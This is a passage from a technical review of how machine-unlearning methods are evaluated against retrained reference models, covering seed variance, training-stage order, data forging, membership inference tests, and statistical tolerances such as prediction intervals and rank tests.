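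The study does help to compare methods. With the first seed, the best *Unmerge* variant scored 0.9868 on the tug-of-war metric, well ahead of the 0.9712 for a rival method that projects out the forgotten features. That lead disappeared when the scores were averaged over three seeds, with *Unmerge* at 0.9716 ± 0.0146 and the rival at 0.9744 ± 0.0046. Other differences held up. In the from-scratch setting, another *Unmerge* variant averaged 0.9756 ± 0.0083, against 0.9263 ± 0.0357 for SalUn, a method that relabels forgotten examples and updates selected weights.

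The from-scratch spreads mix variation in the original model, the unlearning run and the retrained model. The retrained model probably contributes little to them. Its accuracy on the removed classes is zero and its retain accuracy is almost 100%, so it can change the score only through test accuracy, which typically varies by a few tenths of a point. Tang and colleagues could measure its contribution by scoring their three from-scratch retrained models against each other. For the pretrained setting, they would first have to retrain with several data orders.

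Evaluators who keep the checkpoint fixed also need to identify it exactly. The method in *Unmerge* subtracts the checkpoint from the trained weights. When Tang and colleagues substituted a different pretrained version of the same network, one variant's score fell from 0.9868 to 0.0628. They release the checkpoint file with a hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents. Evaluators should also check whether the checkpoint's pretraining data included the forgotten photos. If it did, a model retrained from that checkpoint has still been trained on them.

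### The order of training stages

Language models usually go through several stages of training after pretraining, for example on instructions, then mathematics, then refusals of unsafe requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one method can bring models with different training histories to the same retrained target. They study local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. They measure the distance d between two models as the average squared difference between the models' predictions on test examples.

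Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. Each stage minimizes

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where θ_prev denotes the weights from the previous stage. The second term keeps the new weights near the old ones, so the order leaves a trace. Both models then unlearn k examples, with features X_U and labels y_U, by gradient ascent with step size η. Each step adds (2η/k)X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights. When one model's update is subtracted from the other's, the labels cancel, and the difference Δ between the two sets of weights after t steps is

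Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k)X_UᵀX_U

M stretches every direction that the forgotten examples span, so any initial difference in those directions grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues assume that the data come from continuous distributions, the forgotten examples are linearly independent, and there are at least k test examples. Under these assumptions, such a difference exists with probability one and eventually appears in the predictions. Once d between the two models exceeds 4ε, the models cannot both be within ε of the same retrained model.

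Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, so if it continues, even a single model will generally drift arbitrarily far from any retrained model. This limits the theorem, whose guarantee starts only after a certain number of steps, while developers usually stop early. Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments to test whether models with different histories separate within a few steps.

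The researchers used five Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every model on instructions, facts about fictitious authors, and school mathematics, in that order. Another stage, placed first, second, third or last, taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers then used three local methods to unlearn the refusals.

The position of the refusal stage had a large effect. After one epoch of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusal stage came first and by 2.9 if it came last. Refusals learned last were the slowest to disappear in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from a loss of 22.5 points to a gain of 5.9.

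Without the refusal stage, all four histories consist of the same three stages in the same order, so they share one reference distribution. Outcomes 28 points apart are unlikely to all be typical of that distribution unless it is very wide. But the experiments compare unlearned models with each other rather than with retrained models, so they do not show how wide it is or which history ends up closest to it.

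Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues used four seeds to check random variation only in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The 95% confidence intervals for the log-likelihood of refusals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily. The narrow early intervals support an early effect of training order in that model. The GSM8K differences in the largest models come from a single run per order.

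In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama learned three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers. The researchers trained it on the answers in all six possible orders, then unlearned one of the harmful answers. In four orders, only that answer became less likely, but in the two where the model had learned it first, the other harmful answer also became less likely than the refusal. Yu and colleagues call this deep forgetting and consider it preferable. However, a model retrained without the first harmful answer would still have trained on the second. If the goal is to match that retrained model, the additional drop may be damage to performance on the retain set.

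### More than one defensible reference

In the theorem, the two training histories may have different reference distributions, because training on A and then B can give a different model from training on B and then A, even when there is nothing to unlearn. The natural choice is to keep the order the developer used and delete the forget set from every stage that contains it.

Mixing orders in the reference distribution can hide failures. As an invented example, suppose retrained models average 60% on some task under one order and 80% under another, with a standard deviation of 2 points under each. An equal mix of the two has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10.2 points. An unlearned model that scores 70% would look typical, although neither order would be likely to produce that score.

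The developer may not know the order, for instance after downloading the model from someone else. Georgiev and colleagues allow other references, calling the choice "somewhat arbitrary" because any distribution would do if it does not depend on the forget set and produces useful models. It could come from a different training algorithm or from ensembles of models. The models have to be useful because a classifier that guesses at random is also independent of the forget set. In their own experiments, they mostly use ordinary retraining.

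If several references are acceptable, failing against one shows that the unlearned models differ from that reference, but does not by itself show that the forgotten data still influence the models. An evaluator should choose the reference before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a developer could keep trying references until the method happens to match one.

Other researchers question retraining as a target altogether. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions tied to a retrained model "generally not auditable" and substitutes a test of statistical independence. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show that imitating perfect retraining can expose people who did not ask for deletion. For example, if a service publishes the exact median of a list of salaries, someone who has added many fake high salaries can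 delete them a few at a time and read off real salaries as the median moves down the list.

### The same weights with and without the data

A more basic objection is that a model's weights do not reveal which data produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, published at USENIX Security 2022. They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can hand over the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone.

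Each training update moves the weights by the average gradient over a batch, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a developer has logged every checkpoint and batch. In a process called forging, the developer looks for a substitute for each batch that contains a forgotten example. The substitute must leave out the example and lead to nearly the same next checkpoint. The finished log describes training that never used the example, yet the final weights have not changed. If unlearning only requires weights that training without the data could have produced, the original model already meets that requirement.

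Larger batches make forging easier. If the update from a single example has total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies more than ε from its mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Two batches both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues show that if a developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that the developer can forge using a completely separate dataset, however small the permitted error.

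They also tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random candidate batches and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000, the error (the distance between the two sets of weights) was about 10⁻⁶. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) extends the idea to a "proof of repudiation", a forged log with which a developer denies having used a particular example.

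Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". This rules out calling a model unlearned merely because its weights are close to those of one retrained model. Their argument is weaker against the (ε, δ) definition, which depends on how probable different models are, not just on whether training could produce them. They reply that a developer could choose forged batches so that the whole distribution of checkpoints matches. But that requires picking batches for their gradients, whereas normal training shuffles the data at random. A reference distribution whose stated conditions include random shuffling excludes such forging, and Thudi and colleagues themselves say that definitions based on a model's weights need constraints on the training process.

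### Can a verifier detect forging?

A verifier with the full log can recompute each step and check whether the result matches. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how large the mismatch can be when the log is accurate. In ordinary 32-bit training, recomputing a step changed the weights by at most about 10⁻⁶. Existing forging attacks that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large, so a verifier who knows the normal error size would catch them.

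The margin is smaller in other cases. With bfloat16, a lower-precision number format, honest errors grew, and the errors from whole-batch forgeries were only about 100 times as large. When just one example in a batch of 100 needed replacing, some forgeries produced errors as small as the honest ones. But the attacks did not work consistently throughout training, and a forger has to succeed every time the example appears.

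Setting the threshold is also difficult. For the digit classifier, an honest developer's errors were around 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU. They reached 10⁻⁶ between two GPU models in deterministic mode, so a verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer with different hardware. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues favor a threshold of zero and proved that existing attacks cannot meet it. A threshold of zero works only if the verifier has the original hardware and software.

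These replies weaken forging as a practical attack, but they support the conclusion that an auditor needs to inspect the procedure, because the verifier has to recompute the training log to catch the forger and couldn't do it from the final weights alone.

### What an evaluator can say about one deployed model

An evaluator who has compared many unlearned and retrained models can make a claim about the unlearning procedure. To apply that claim to a deployed model, the developer must also show that the procedure produced the model, for example with logs that an auditor can recompute. The evaluator can also describe the deployed model directly, for example by reporting that its forget accuracy falls within the range of 40 retrained models, but this is a weaker claim than saying the model has forgotten the data.

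Proving that a single model still carries the data is also difficult. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain why with an example in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Suppose that, among models never trained on a certain photo, half have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen photo. A test that treats a loss below 0.5 as evidence of training will wrongly flag half of these models. An evaluator who estimates this error rate from one model's losses on the other unseen photos will get zero, and would discover the mistake only by testing more retrained models.

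Zhang and colleagues also describe a test that avoids retraining. Before training, a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later, someone ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never used the article, and nothing else in its training depended on the number, the publisher's number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. The randomness comes from the choice of number, so this holds for any training seed, hardware or stage order.

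The same test can be run after unlearning. If the true number ranked near the top, that would be strong evidence that the model still depends on the forgotten article. A rank near the bottom would also be evidence, because some methods push the loss on forgotten examples too high. A rank in the middle would not prove that the influence is gone. The test also works only if someone planted the number before training, which is rarely the case when a deletion request arrives.

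### A protocol statement

An evaluator can publish the choices in a short paragraph beside the results. This one is for an image classifier, and all its details are invented:

> The reference distribution consists of 40 models retrained without one fixed forget set of 500 images. Each run had a different training seed, which set the new output layer's initial weights, the data order and the augmentation. Hardware nondeterminism was on. All runs used the same GPU model, software versions, order of training stages and pretrained checkpoint (hash attached). The checkpoint's pretraining data did not include the forget set. The hyperparameters came from a single search on the retain set. The 40 unlearned models came from 40 original models with different training seeds, and each had its own unlearning seed. The results apply to this unlearning procedure under these conditions. The deployed model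 is one of the 40 unlearned models, and its training log is available to auditors.

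## How comparison with one retrained model misjudges methods in both directions

Suppose an evaluator retrained a model thousands of times and recorded one metric, such as forget accuracy, for each copy. With a random forget set and long training, the results would be roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A single-reference comparison takes one draw R from this distribution and scores an unlearned model by the gap |U − R|, where U is the unlearned model's result. The evaluator wants to know how U compares with the whole distribution, but R may be far from μ. About 32% of retrained models lie more than one σ from μ, and about 5% lie more than two.

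### Failing a good method

Let R′ be the result of a second retrained model. This model is perfect by definition, so ideally its gap would be zero. But R′ − R has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², because the variances of independent draws add. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π), so

E|R′ − R| = √2σ × √(2/π) ≈ 1.13σ

and 5% of such gaps exceed 1.96 × √2σ ≈ 2.77σ. If σ is 1 percentage point, an evaluator who rejects every gap above 1 point will reject 48% of genuinely retrained models.

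Running the unlearning method more often does not help, because every run is compared with the same R. If R lies 2σ above μ, half of all retrained models are more than 2σ away from it. A method that reproduces the reference distribution exactly would then average about 2σ below R. More runs would only shrink the error bar around that average, making the failure look more certain.

### Passing a bad method

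Now suppose an unlearned model lies 3σ above μ. Only 0.3% of retrained models are that far from the mean in either direction. But if R lies 2σ above μ, the unlearned model is only 1σ from R, which is less than the average gap between two retrained models.

A reference that extreme, on the required side, occurs only 2.3% of the time. But few evaluators can require gaps of 1σ or less, because they would reject so many good models. If they accept gaps up to 2.77σ, so that 95% of genuine retrainings pass, the bad model passes whenever R is more than 0.23σ above μ, which happens 41% of the time.

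A similar misjudgment could occur with the models in *Erased, but Not Gone*, where Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class from image classifiers. They then trained the classifiers again on five of the forgotten images and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90% after 44 to 48 epochs, and the other three never did. Models unlearned with a method named Amnesiac also never reached it, in three runs. An evaluator who compared Amnesiac with only one of those three retrained models would have found a perfect match on this test. But Amnesiac's internal features for the forgotten images were very different from those of the retrained models. Its average centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1, was 0.087 against the retrained models, which typically scored about 0.8 against each other.

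### Reversing a ranking

Suppose retrained models have a mean forget accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Method A scores 84% and method B scores 86.5%, so A is closer to the mean. But B is closer to any single retrained model that scores above 85.25%, the midpoint between the two methods. That midpoint is only 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so B looks better in about 40% of comparisons with one retrained model.

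In general, if A and B miss μ by a and b on opposite sides, with b larger, then B wins when the reference lies more than (b − a)/2 from μ in B's direction, so the result depends on the difference between the errors and not on their sizes. Rankings are safer when both methods miss on the same side. If A scored 86% instead, the midpoint would be 86.25%, and B would win only 11% of the time. Rankings are therefore least reliable when one method forgets too little and the other forgets too much.

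Averaging the results of n retrained models before computing the gap reduces the reference's standard deviation to σ/√n. In the original example, this lowers the chance that B wins to about 21% with 10 references and about 9% with 30.

### Rewarding models at the center

A method that always lands exactly on μ has an average gap of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, from one reference, compared with 1.13σ for a genuine retraining. It would score better than the retraining 65% of the time. But it doesn't satisfy the definition of unlearning, because its models don't vary as retrained models do. More generally, a method with mean μ and standard deviation s has an average gap of √(2/π) × √(σ² + s²), so reducing s improves the score even when s is already below σ.

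Averaging several references makes this problem worse:

| References averaged | Average gap, method always at μ | Average gap, genuine retraining | Chance that the method at μ scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80σ | 1.13σ | 65% |
| 10 | 0.25σ | 0.84σ | 82% |
| 30 | 0.15σ | 0.81σ | 89% |

As the number of retrained reference models grows, their average approaches μ, though individual retrained models still differ from it. More references therefore make rankings by distance from μ more reliable, but only comparing the distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained models can show that a method's results vary too little.

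Tu and colleagues describe a related flaw in judging unlearning by membership inference. Retraining is the ideal, but it is not guaranteed to get the lowest attack success, so an approximate method can appear to beat it. They remove this flaw by averaging over every split of the data.

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, object to absolute gaps for a different reason. A method that keeps training on the retain set can end up with better test accuracy than the retrained model, and an absolute gap penalizes it for this, so they use signed differences in their tug-of-war score. On any one metric, this also stops the choice of retrained model from affecting the ranking, because subtracting the same retrained result from two methods' results doesn't change their order. But the score no longer measures closeness to retraining. For example, if a method's forget accuracy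 were 10 points below the retrained model's, its score would be multiplied by 1.10, so a method can raise its score by forgetting too much.

### Tuning toward one reference

Developers often choose an unlearning method's hyperparameters by comparing its results with those of a retrained model. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a grid search for each method to match its accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets to those of retraining. *LoTUS* (2025) tried four values of one hyperparameter for its method of the same name and kept the value with the smallest average gap from the retrained model.

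If the search uses one reference and can move forget accuracy freely, it will bring forget accuracy to R. The reported gap is then close to zero, although R lies 0.80σ from μ on average. Against a fresh reference, the tuned model's gap would average 1.13σ.

A coarse search has the same problem. Suppose μ is 85% and σ is 1 point again, and four settings give forget accuracies of 83%, 84.5%, 86% and 87.5% (invented figures). The second setting is the closest to μ, but the search picks it only 49% of the time. It picks the third setting 36% of the time and one of the two worst settings the rest of the time. The chosen setting's gap from the single retrained model averages about 0.4 points, roughly a third of the average gap between two retrained models. Developers can remove this bias from the score by tuning against one set of retrained models and reporting gaps from another.

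An unlearned model can also match the average accuracy of retrained models and still differ from them in other ways. Naderloui and colleagues tuned a method based on gradient ascent to match that average, but their membership attack still correctly flagged at least 20% of the unlearned examples it targeted, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Distances between outputs and weights

Some evaluators compare predicted probabilities instead of accuracies. For an example x, let u(x) be the unlearned model's probabilities, r(x) those of a random retrained model, and m(x) the average over all retrained models. If s²(x) is the total variance of r(x) around m(x), the expected squared distance is

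E‖u(x) − r(x)‖² = ‖u(x) − m(x)‖² + s²(x)

The noise adds the same constant to every method's score. If the unlearned model also varies between runs, its variance adds to the score too, so a model that really was retrained scores 2s²(x) on average.

Suppose s² is 0.04. A method that always predicts the average m(x) scores 0.04, a biased method that misses m(x) by a squared distance of 0.01 scores 0.05, and a genuine retraining scores 0.08. The biased method therefore looks only slightly worse than the method that predicts the average, and much better than retraining. The constant s² raises both methods' expected scores equally, so it doesn't change their order. But with one reference, the score also includes a random cross term, −2(u − m)·(r − m), which can change the order. Averaging over many examples shrinks this term, unless the retrained model's deviations are correlated across examples.

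The constant can be large for some examples and negligible for others. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) studies federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper removes one of ten participants and retrains the model several times with the other nine. For some of the forgotten examples, the probability of correct classification varied widely between the retrained models, and the paper concludes that a single retrained model is hard to use as a reliable baseline.

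Kullback–Leibler divergences need a noise floor for the same reason. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, eight of nine methods diverge from the retrained model by 0.48 to 0.66 on forgotten CIFAR-10 images. The row for retraining contains only a dash. If a second retrained model scored 0.45, all eight methods would be close to ideal, but if it scored 0.05, all eight would be far off.

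Distances between weights are even harder to interpret. Let w₀ be the original model's weights, d the change that unlearning makes, and w_R the retrained model's weights. Then

‖w₀ + d − w_R‖² = ‖w₀ − w_R‖² + ‖d‖² + 2d·(w₀ − w_R)

Two separately trained networks usually end up with weights far apart, so the distance from an unlearned model to one retrained model mostly reflects their separate training. As an invented example, suppose the original and retrained models are 31.5 apart, and unlearning moves the original's weights by 3 in an unrelated direction. The distance to the retrained model becomes 31.6, whether or not unlearning removed any of the deleted data's influence.

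The ten-seed experiments in *SUPREME* show this effect in classifiers of celebrity faces. When six methods removed whole identities from an 18-layer network, their weight distances from the retrained model all fell between 31.5 and 32.3, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4, although their forget gaps ranged from 0 to 89 points. This happened even though the original and retrained models shared a training seed.

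Weight distances varied more for a transformer that started from a pretrained checkpoint, but they were still misleading. Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set, had the smallest distance, 34.0, despite a forget gap of 17.9 points. Two other methods had no forget gap but distances of 63.4 and 86.8. Here the distance seems mostly to reflect how far each method moved the weights.

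### Recomputing published results

The 2.77σ figure applies to any results table that gives the spread of the retrained models. The CIFAR-10 rows below come from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, whose method is RELOAD, and the face rows come from *SUPREME*. The calculation treats each published "±" for retraining as σ. Except for the loss, all figures are percentage points of forget accuracy.

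| Experiment | σ | 2.77σ | Methods with gaps no larger than 2.77σ | Gaps of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 0.72 | 2.0 | Fine-tuning 1.45, RELOAD 1.83 | 3.68 to 75.65 (seven methods) |
| CIFAR-10, same images, loss | 0.08 | 0.22 | RELOAD 0.05, Fisher 0.07, fine-tuning 0.16, four others at 0.21 | 0.26 and 1.88 |
| Faces, 18 random photos, transformer | 5.74 | 15.9 | Fine-tuning +8.33, Bad Teacher −8.33 | −55.00 to −89.44 (three methods) |
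| Faces, 18 random photos, 18-layer network | 8.47 | 23.5 | Fine-tuning +2.78 | −35.00 to −75.00 (four methods) |
| Faces, whole identities, 18-layer network | 0.00 | 0.0 | Two methods at 0.00 | 0.26 to 89.44 (four methods) |

On CIFAR-10, an unlucky reference probably doesn't explain the forget gaps of seven of the nine methods. The order of the best two is less certain. Fine-tuning on the retain set beats RELOAD by 0.38 points, but the table lists absolute gaps, so a reader can't tell whether the two methods fall on the same side of μ. If they do, a single reference would have to lie about 2.3σ from μ to reverse their order, which has roughly a 1% chance. If they fall on opposite sides, it would have to lie only 0.26σ away, which has about a 40% chance.

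The loss figures support even fewer distinctions. Two retrained models would differ in loss by 0.09 on average, so RELOAD and the Fisher method, which perturbs weights that matter to the forgotten data, are both closer to the reference than another retrained model would typically be. The paper reports that RELOAD beats all other methods "by large margins" on retain accuracy, forget error and membership inference, but RELOAD's retain accuracy of 99.49% is below SalUn's 99.78%. On membership inference, RELOAD has a gap of 0.00 and SSD, a weight-dampening method, has a gap of 0.01, while the standard deviation among retrained models is 0.01. SSD had reduced the model's retain accuracy to 20%, so a badly damaged model can score almost the same as a retrained one on this metric.

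With the transformer on the 18 random faces, Fine-tuning and Bad Teacher are equally far from retraining, one 8.33 points above it and the other 8.33 below. *SUPREME* prints Bad Teacher's result in bold as the best, but any small shift in the reference would decide which method is closer. Over the ten seeds, both methods' average differences from retraining are unlikely to be chance, since their standard errors are 1.7 and 2.5 points. In a single run, the same gap would be one or two photos out of 18 and would mean very little. Because each seed also drew new photos, the σ in these rows probably overstates the variation on any one forget set.

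Signed averages can also hide failures. On the 18-layer network, fine-tuning has an average difference of 2.78 points, but the standard deviation is 24.32. Its accuracies are consistent with nine successful runs that scored too high and one failed run that scored far too low, so the average looks good partly because these errors offset each other.

### Rankings without a measured spread

When a paper has only one retrained model, the reader has to guess σ. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues recommend a setting that scores 0.56 points below their oracle on 5,000 forgotten images, while the runner-up scores 1.24 points below it. The order would reverse if μ were more than 0.90 points below the oracle. With this many images, a reversal would be very unlikely if errors on different images were independent (σ of about 0.3 points), but the chance would be roughly 35% if those errors had a correlation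 of 0.01 (σ of about 2.3 points).

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also trained the oracle for only 35 epochs, compared with 50 for the original model, and using more seeds would not correct this difference. The shorter training may explain part of why the oracle's test accuracy is about 4 points below the original's. They rejected two settings for forgetting too little, because these scored almost 4 points above the oracle on the forgotten images. If retraining for 50 epochs gave an average forget accuracy above 87.9%, the better of those two settings would be closer to retraining than the recommended setting.

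Combining metrics can make small differences look more precise than they are. *LoTUS* averages the absolute gaps in forget, retain and test accuracy and in the accuracy of a membership attack. For a transformer on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset, its method scores 0.0150 and plain fine-tuning scores 0.0175. Every average there is a multiple of 0.0025, as if the researchers had rounded the four accuracies to whole percentage points before averaging. If so, the method wins by a total of one percentage point across all four metrics, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

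*FaLW* (2026) also ranks methods by an average of four gaps and gives retraining a gap of exactly 0.00. In its CIFAR-100 results, the fourth metric is always 100 minus forget accuracy. For example, retraining's two scores are 64.82 and 35.18. The average therefore counts the forget-accuracy gap twice, including any error from an unrepresentative retrained model.

### When one retrained model is enough

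The usual argument for using a single reference is that retraining takes too long. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, retraining took 229 minutes and *LoTUS* took 13, so retraining ten references would take 38 hours. For larger models, retraining even one reference may be impractical, and *LoTUS* proposes a score that needs no retrained model.

This defense is weaker for studies that compare many methods, because the same retrained models can serve as references for every method. Running each of the nine unlearning methods in that experiment once took 262 minutes in total, longer than one retraining. Training a second reference model for the same forget set would have taken less time than running every method again.

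A better defense of comparing with one retrained model is that retrained models often vary less than the methods under test, as Lanyon and colleagues found. In that case, an unlucky choice of original model can distort the results more than an unlucky choice of retrained model.

One reference can also be enough to reject a method when the gap is very large. If an unlearned model has a gap g from R, it lies at least g − |R − μ| from μ, and |R − μ| is below 1.96σ for 95% of references. The evaluator therefore needs only an upper limit on σ. For accuracy on n examples with independent errors, that limit is √(0.25/n), or 2.2 points for 500 examples. A 10-point gap on a forget set of that size would put the model at least 5.6 points from μ for 95% of references. The limit fails if the errors are strongly correlated. When the forget set is a whole class, σ is close to zero, so one reference is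 enough to judge an 89-point gap like the one in *SUPREME*.

A small gap from one retrained model is weak evidence that a method works. The gap may be small only because that retrained model happened to be close, and it doesn't show whether the method's models vary as much as retrained ones.

On CIFAR-10, Yong and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods with ten retrained models and kept another retrained model as a check. For the forgotten images, pairs of retrained models had CKA scores of roughly 0.78 to 0.84, while no unlearning method averaged above 0.63. Almost any one of the ten would probably have been enough to reject all seven methods. For the retained images, the best method scored 0.915 and the retrained pairs ranged from 0.914 to 0.936, so the result was inconclusive even with ten references. For larger datasets and networks, they used only one reference and described those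 results as qualitative.

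## Setting tolerances from the differences between retrained models

An evaluator with several retrained models can measure how much they differ from each other and use this to set a tolerance for how far an unlearned model may differ from them. The evaluator should set the tolerance before testing any unlearned models, because someone who has already seen a promising method differ from the retrained models by 1.8 points will find it easy to argue for a tolerance of 2.

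1. State the reference distribution and train K retrained models, each with its own training seed.
2. Compute every metric for each retrained model, using the same examples, hardware and software.
3. Measure the differences between the retrained models, which give the noise floor.
4. Write down the tolerance, the metrics, the number of unlearned models and any absolute limits.
5. Score the unlearned models, each made from its own original model.

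Two controls show whether the tolerance is useful. A further retrained model should usually pass, and the original model should fail. If the original model passes, the metric can't show whether a method has made the model forget anything, because a developer who did nothing would also pass. For example, *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found little separation between original and retrained models in one experiment, even though retraining is exact unlearning.

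### A range for one more retrained model

If unlearning worked perfectly, an unlearned model would be one more draw from the reference distribution. A natural tolerance is therefore the range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time, called a prediction interval:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/K)

The mean and the standard deviation s come from the K retrained models. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's variation and the 1/K for the uncertainty in the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom and is larger than the usual 1.96 because s is an estimate.

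If the results are normally distributed, a genuinely retrained model passes 95% of the time for any K. With few references, the interval has to be very wide to achieve this, so bad models can pass too. The last column below gives the chance of passing for an unlearned model three true standard deviations from the true mean.

| Retrained models (K) | Half-width of the interval | Chance that the bad model passes |
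|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0s | 69% |
| 5 | 3.0s | 43% |
| 10 | 2.4s | 14% |
| 30 | 2.1s | under 1% |

Suppose five retrained models have forget accuracies of 84.1%, 85.3%, 86.0%, 84.8% and 85.8% (all figures in this example are invented). Their mean is 85.2% and s is 0.77 points. The half-width is 2.776 × 0.77 × √1.2, or about 2.35 points, so the interval runs from 82.9% to 87.5%. An evaluator who had only the first retrained model and allowed the same 2.35 points around it would accept anything from 81.8% to 86.4%.

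| Method | Forget accuracy | Verdict from the first reference | Verdict from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0% | Fail | Pass |
| B | 82.0% | Pass | Fail |
| C | 85.5% | Pass | Pass |
| D | 89.0% | Fail | Fail |

The first reference happened to be the lowest of the five, so comparing against it makes method B look better than method A, even though method B forgets too much and method A is closer to the average.

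With three references, the interval can be so wide that it is almost meaningless. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek fine-tuning runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. If those were the scores of three retrained models, the interval would run from 52 to 96.

### Ranks instead of a bell curve

The interval also assumes that the results follow a bell curve, which they may not. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examined 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their training seed. Most had similar accuracies, but the worst tenth were at least two percentage points below the median, and the worst network was eight points below. Ten runs would include none of the worst 5% about 60% of the time, so an evaluator could easily set a tolerance without knowing that such runs exist.

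A rank test avoids the assumption by ranking the unlearned model's result among the K retrained results. If unlearning is exact and the runs are independent, each of the K + 1 results is equally likely to be the highest, so the unlearned model ranks highest with probability 1/(K + 1). An evaluator who fails a model only when it ranks highest needs 19 retrained models for a 5% error rate. An evaluator who fails a model when it ranks either highest or lowest needs 39 for the same error rate.

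With only five references, the rank test can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 17%, even for a model that scored 100%, because it ignores how far that score is above the others. The prediction interval would easily reject this model, but only by assuming that the bell curve holds far beyond the five observed results. That assumption is usually reasonable when the gap is very large, but training more references is safer when the gap is borderline.

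### Distances need their own noise floor

Pairs of Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images despite having almost the same accuracy. An unlearned model that disagrees with a retrained model on 11% of images is therefore about as close to it as another retrained model would be.

The evaluator can measure this floor by training a second, held-out batch of retrained models and computing each one's distance from the references. The evaluator then ranks the unlearned model's distance among these, and with 19 held-out models the rank test works as before. To save compute, the evaluator can instead use a single batch, pooling the unlearned model with K retrained models and computing each model's average distance from all the others. Under exact unlearning, each model is equally likely to be the farthest out, so the probability that the unlearned model is farthest is again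 1/(K + 1). Neither version detects an unlearned model that is suspiciously close to the center.

Ten retrained models form 45 pairs, but these are not 45 independent observations because the pairs share models. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) proved in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* that the extra pairs don't strengthen the result. Even if an additional model is farther from each of k runs than any two of those runs are from each other, the p-value is still at least 1/(k + 1).

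Their study was about fine-tuning rather than unlearning, but it faced the same problem of deciding how large a change must be to exceed the difference between two runs of the same recipe. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to call software functions. They mapped which of its internal features tend to be active together, and measured the share of the strongest links that differ between two models. By this measure, fine-tuned models differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.062, while two fine-tuned models trained with different seeds but otherwise identically differed from each other by 0.034 to 0.038. Someone with only one fine-tuned model would have attributed the whole change from the original to the training data.

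All four of their seeded runs lay outside the range of differences between runs, by almost 18 standard deviations on average. With only four runs, though, the rank guarantee was still 1/5. They later trained 20 runs, all of which lay outside the range, and the guarantee improved to 1/21.

Chen and colleagues also found that hardware can change a verdict. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on preferences between answers for 12, 29 or 60 steps. At first, zero, two and four of the four runs at each length lay outside the range, which looked like an effect of longer training. But they had run some of the models on a different type of GPU, and this alone changed the measurement about as much as changing the seed. When they repeated the analysis on one type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. An evaluator should therefore score retrained and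 unlearned models on the same hardware, even if they were trained on different hardware.

Some tests have a built-in tolerance. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, compared one network's confidence scores with the average scores of the others. With thousands of test images, a standard test for equal distributions can reject equality over even a trivial difference, so they looked for the smallest share of images they would have to discard for the network to pass. Averaging makes very uncertain and very confident scores rarer, so even a typical network may pass only after some images are discarded. To judge unlearning, the evaluator would have to compare the share discarded for the unlearned model with the shares discarded for retrained models.

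### Several metrics at once

Yong and colleagues compared models on six measures of their internal features, using the differences between ten retrained models as the normal range. Their held-out retrained model was within the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. The inconclusive result is not surprising, because each additional measure is another chance for a perfect model to fall outside the range.

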